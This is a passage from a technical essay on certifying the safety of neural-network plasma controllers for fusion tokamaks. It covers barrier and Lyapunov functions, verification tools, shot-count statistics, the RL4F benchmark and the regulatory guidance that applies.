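where a is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. At the limit h is zero and may not fall at all, so a system that starts safe stays safe.

Take again the plasma whose stored heat W must stay below 1.2 MJ, with dW/dt = P − W/τ and beams of up to 10 MW. With h = 1.2 − W and a = 10 per second, the condition becomes

P ≤ W/τ + 10·(1.2 − W)

If the plasma holds its heat well, with τ = 0.15 seconds, the limit is 12 − 3.33·W. Software can enforce it during a shot by replacing any command above the limit with the nearest permitted one. The beams can then run at full power until W reaches 0.6 MJ, after which the limit falls to 8 MW at 1.2 MJ. A fixed clamp would have to stay at 8 MW throughout.

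A Lyapunov function V is for proving that the system settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and shrinks at every step:

V(x′) − V(x) ≤ −κ·V(x)

with κ between 0 and 1. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, give a two-dimensional example with x′ = x + 0.1·u and the controller u = −x. Each step multiplies x by 0.9. If V is the sum of the squared coordinates, each step multiplies V by 0.81, so the inequality holds for κ = 0.1.

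The proof must also show that the state can't leave the region where the inequality was checked. Earlier methods certified only the area inside the largest contour of V that fits in this region. In the example, the region is a square and the contour is a circle covering 79 per cent of it. Yang's group certifies the whole square by checking separately that the next state stays inside it.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) points out that the verifier does not have to analyze long trajectories, because the inequality concerns one step from each state. This would suit a tokamak controller that acts thousands of times in a shot. Finding V is the hard part. Yang and colleagues train it together with the controller, search for states that break the inequality, and add those states to the training data. They run a rigorous verifier only at the end.

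### When the controller has only an estimate

Both kinds of function depend on the state, which a plasma controller has to estimate. Dean's group adds a margin for this. If the estimate x̂ is never wrong by more than ε, the command must satisfy

(dh/dt computed at x̂) − ε·(L₁ + L₂ + L₃·|u|) ≥ −a·h(x̂)

The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ measure how steeply the terms of the original condition change with the state. In the heating example, L₁ is 1/τ, L₂ is 10 and L₃ is zero. An error of up to 0.06 MJ in the stored heat then lowers the permitted power by 0.06 × 16.7 = 1 MW, and the plasma can settle at no more than 1.1 MJ if the estimate is accurate. The formula is conservative because it adds worst cases that can't all occur together. For this simple plasma, a direct calculation shows that a reduction of 0.2 MW would be enough.

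The hidden value of τ causes more trouble. Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state, which is false when a system cannot be fully measured. Two plasmas can hold the same heat but have different values of τ, so that one loses heat much more slowly. If the software uses τ = 0.1 when the true value is 0.15, it permits 10 MW at every level of stored heat, and the plasma exceeds its limit.

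The software can always assume the worst value of τ, 0.15. An ordinary plasma with τ = 0.1 then settles at 0.9 MJ, compared with 1.0 MJ without a safeguard and 0.8 MJ under the fixed clamp. Adding the full 1 MW margin for measurement error lowers this to 0.83 MJ, only 0.03 MJ more than under the clamp, which doesn't require measuring the heat.

Dean's group tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, an ordinary barrier filter let the vehicle leave the safe set, while the robust filter kept it inside. The group then estimated position and tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 of them. The robust filter again succeeded, although the largest error was 0.201, slightly more than the 0.2 it was designed for. For the learned estimator, the group's error bound has the form

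error ≤ L·γ + σ/√N

where N is the number of training examples within a distance γ of the true state, and L and σ are constants. A guarantee near a limit therefore needs plenty of data from near that limit, which is where tokamak operators least want to collect it.

Yang and colleagues instead treat the estimation error as part of the state. A second network estimates the hidden state from the readings, and the Lyapunov function covers both the true state and the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. They certified a pendulum controller that measures only the angle and has to infer the speed, and a controller for a drone that moves in a vertical plane and measures distances along six lidar rays. The drone problem had eight variables, half of them estimation errors, and took 8.9 hours to verify. A six-variable drone problem in which the controller received the true state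 took 1.1 hours.

These were among the first formal guarantees for neural controllers that work from partial measurements, but they allow for uncertainty only in the starting state and the starting estimate. They assume the sensor has no noise or bias, so the method as it stands wouldn't cover a reading that stays 50 MJ too high for a whole shot.

### How large a system the tools can handle

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which four tools attempted 12 closed-loop problems. The largest systems had 12 state variables, and no network had more than a thousand neurons.

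The largest system proved safe was a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone. The proof covers every starting position and velocity within 0.4 of zero in each direction, and shows that the drone reaches and holds an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 m within 5 seconds, or 50 control steps. The tool CORA completed the proof in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the range of starting conditions into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour, while JuliaReach succeeded only when the range was a hundredth as wide in each direction.

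Nonlinearity can also be an obstacle. A spacecraft-docking problem with only four variables remained unsolved because the permitted speed depends nonlinearly on the distance. Simulated dockings looked stable, but the sets CORA computed grew until they were useless.

The set of solved problems was essentially the same as in 2025. Some proofs are getting much faster. On one problem from the 2025 competition, CLIPPER took 0.7 seconds, while two earlier solvers of a similar type took 562 and 984 seconds. But none of the six tools that Akinwande and colleagues compared could settle the discrete-time version of the quadrotor problem.

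Tokamak problems are much larger. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned model of DIII-D that is compact by the standards of plasma physics but still larger than anything in the competition.

| | Quadrotor | Learned model of DIII-D | Magnetic control on TCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 12 variables | 25 variables, plus 256 memory values per network | Coil and wall currents, and the magnetic field throughout the plasma |
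| Commands | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Control steps | 50 | Up to 180 | 20,000 in two seconds |

The policies are small enough for verification. Those trained on the DIII-D model typically have two or three layers of 256 neurons, within the competition's range. The difficulty is the plasma model, which consists of 25 networks with roughly 6,000 neurons each, because a proof would have to bound their output at every step. The TCV simulator is even harder to enclose in simple bounds because it solves the Grad–Shafranov equation at every step.

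Proofs can cover systems with more than twelve variables when those systems are made of many connected parts. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) is about such proofs. A plasma is harder to divide into parts because every coil acts on all of it.

Some tokamak tasks may already be small enough to verify. The vertical controller on EXL-50U had one main reading, one voltage to set and a linear model of the plasma, so present tools might be able to verify a reduced version. But Xing's group had to more than double the simulated position signal before the model matched the machine, so a proof based on the uncorrected model would not have applied to the real plasma.

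### Why a proof inherits the model's errors

In the vertical-control example, with a growth factor of 1.15, a proof can certify that the controller keeps any plasma that starts within 4 mm of centre inside that range. If the real growth rate is twice as high, the factor is 1.32. A plasma 3 mm off centre then moves to 3.26 mm in one step, even without a disturbance, and continues outward. The proof contains no mistake, but it assumes the wrong growth rate. Doyle's LQG controller failed in the same way, since it was optimal for a model that was slightly wrong.

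An engineer can account for the uncertainty by proving safety for every growth factor up to 1.32. This shrinks the certified range from 4 mm to 1.9 mm, and someone still has to justify the 1.32 limit from measurements.

A seemingly minor modelling choice can change whether a controller passes verification. In one competition problem, a network must bring a pendulum into a target range within half a second and keep it there until one second has passed. Three tools proved that it does, assuming that each command stays constant for 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, modelled the command as updating continuously and found a starting position from which the pendulum arrives too late. Both results are correct for their own models, but digital controllers hold their commands between updates, so the first assumption is closer to practice.

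Language models may soon make such proofs much less work to produce. *LLM2Cert* (2026) uses them to write certificates, such as barrier functions, which an automatic solver or the proof checker Lean then verifies. This is a sensible division of labour because the checker rejects a bad certificate regardless of how it was produced. *BarrierBench* (2025) tests how well language models handle this kind of safety verification.

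But every such theorem assumes that the plasma obeys certain equations. Lean can confirm that safety follows from this assumption, but only measurements can show whether the assumption is true. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scale and correct, useful abstractions of the learning environment among the open challenges for reinforcement learning. Proofs that took little work to produce would help indirectly, because engineers could repeat one for hundreds of variants of the model to find which error invalidates it first, and so which quantity they most need to measure.

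### Counting failures on the machine

Tests on the real machine don't depend on a model of the plasma. If each shot fails independently with probability p, the chance of n shots in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Shots without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
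| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even if both DIII-D shots with learned profile control count as successes, they rule out only failure rates above 78 per cent. That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the failure rate. The controller may be excellent, but two shots are very little evidence either way.

A 1 per cent bound requires 299 shots without a failure, which would take about 75 hours of continuous operation at TCV's pace of one shot every 15 minutes. A controller with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the bound, would have only a 22 per cent chance of completing them without a failure. If one shot fails, the same bound requires 473 shots in total. On a machine like ITER, failures during such a test could do serious damage.

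The calculation also assumes that shots are independent and carry the same risk. On a tokamak the condition of the wall changes, sensors drift and heating sources fail, often for a whole day at a time. Suppose a team runs 30 clean shots on each of ten days, and the main danger is a wall condition that varies from day to day. The 300 shots sample only ten wall conditions, so the upper bound on the share of dangerous days is 26 per cent, compared with the 1 per cent bound that 300 independent samples would give.

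The count applies to one controller in one kind of plasma. Retraining the policy produces a new controller, so strictly the count starts again. In the tearing experiment, each value of the risk threshold had its own policy, so each policy ran for only one or two shots.

Simulated shots take far less time than real ones. The TCV rampdown model could run about 10,000 rampdowns per second, so 2,995 would take about 0.3 seconds. If none failed, the failure rate would be below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for simulated plasmas.

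### RL4F: scoring policies in a learned simulator

Bao and colleagues, mainly from the University of Hong Kong and Carnegie Mellon University, have built RL4F, a public benchmark for comparing ways of training plasma controllers without a tokamak. Sina's *不上真机，如何评测等离子体控制器？* (2026) reported in December that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted it. The June version had four tasks, which were controlling the profiles of rotation, density, electron temperature and pressure, and the accepted version has six.

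The group first trained a reference model, an ensemble of 25 networks, on about 18,000 DIII-D shots. They then gave the model the starting states and actuator commands of 5,882 real shots and had it generate the plasma's response in steps of 20 ms. They trained policies with twelve methods on 5,282 of these generated shots, without access to the reference model. For the final score, they had each policy control the reference model from the starting points of 300 other shots, ten times each, and measured how far the profiles were from their targets.

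The table gives average errors in each quantity's own units. Imitation means copying the commands in the data. MOPO penalises a policy for relying on uncertain predictions, RAMBO trains the policy against a deliberately pessimistic model, and COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

| Task | Best method | Its error | Imitation | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | RAMBO | 8.03 | 17.76 | 8.03 |
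| Density | COMBO | 0.691 | 0.860 | 1.583 |
| Electron temperature | MOPO | 0.193 | 0.323 | 0.655 |
| Pressure | MOPO | 5,199 | 8,775 | 5,358 |

The best method in each task learned its own model of the plasma from the data and reduced the error by 20 to 55 per cent compared with imitation. But RAMBO, the best for rotation, was the worst of the twelve methods for density and temperature, so success on one profile is a poor reason to trust a method on another. Two of the reinforcement-learning methods, MOBILE and BAMCTS, had errors of 26.9 and 24.4 for rotation, so Bao and colleagues overstate the results when they write that the reinforcement-learning methods beat imitation in all tasks.

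How well a score in RL4F predicts performance on DIII-D depends on how closely the reference model resembles the machine. On real shots outside its training data, the model explained 71 to 89 per cent of the variation in the main components of the pressure profile, but only 30 to 45 per cent for rotation. Models trained on shots generated by the reference model explained 81 to 91 per cent of the variation in rotation in other generated shots. The benchmark's artificial plasma is therefore much easier to learn than the real one, and a method that copes with model errors in RL4F has been tested against smaller errors than it would encounter on DIII-D.

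The artificial plasma is also less noisy. The generator averages 25 random samples at every step, which cuts the random variation to about a fifth, and the final evaluation omits this variation. The policies also receive smooth profiles instead of the noisy real-time ones that badly degraded rotation control in Sonker's simulations.

The score also does not measure safety. The reward depends only on the distance from the target profile, so it does not penalize a policy for bringing the plasma close to a disruption. The data cover only the steady main phase of each shot, with outliers removed, so they include few examples of a plasma approaching disruption.

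RL4F is still useful for screening. It gives every method the same data and the same test, and a method that can't control an easy simulation of DIII-D probably isn't worth trying on the real machine. Bao's group points out that policies trained on the same ensemble have worked on DIII-D, though in the rotation experiment they cite, the profile moved toward its target but stayed offset from it. They also say that a good score can't replace tests on a real device. Running several of the twelve methods on DIII-D would be a more convincing check, because it would show whether they rank in the same order as on RL4F.

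### What regulators ask for

The main regulatory decisions on fusion concern radiation and set no test for learned controllers. In April 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive by-product material rather than as reactors. Those rules also cover material made in particle accelerators. Britain's Energy Act 2023 exempted fusion plants from nuclear site licensing. Under such rules, a disruption probably matters to the regulator mainly if it could release tritium or radioactive dust, while the operator bears the loss from a melted wall.

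In 2024, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. Its non-binding principles recommend basing the amount of scrutiny on the consequences of a failure and on how much the system does without a human. They also recommend established safety engineering around the AI component.

Aviation guidance is more detailed. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that the training data cover them. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning, the method used to train most of the tokamak policies, for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, also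 from 2024, distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in operation. It favours introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low.

The tokamak policies are the easier case by that distinction, because their weights stay fixed during a shot, whereas the cooling controller retrained itself every day. The European requirement would be harder to meet. A team can list the plasma resistances and profiles it used in training, but these are partly hidden during a shot, so the team may be unable to tell whether the plasma is still inside the approved range.
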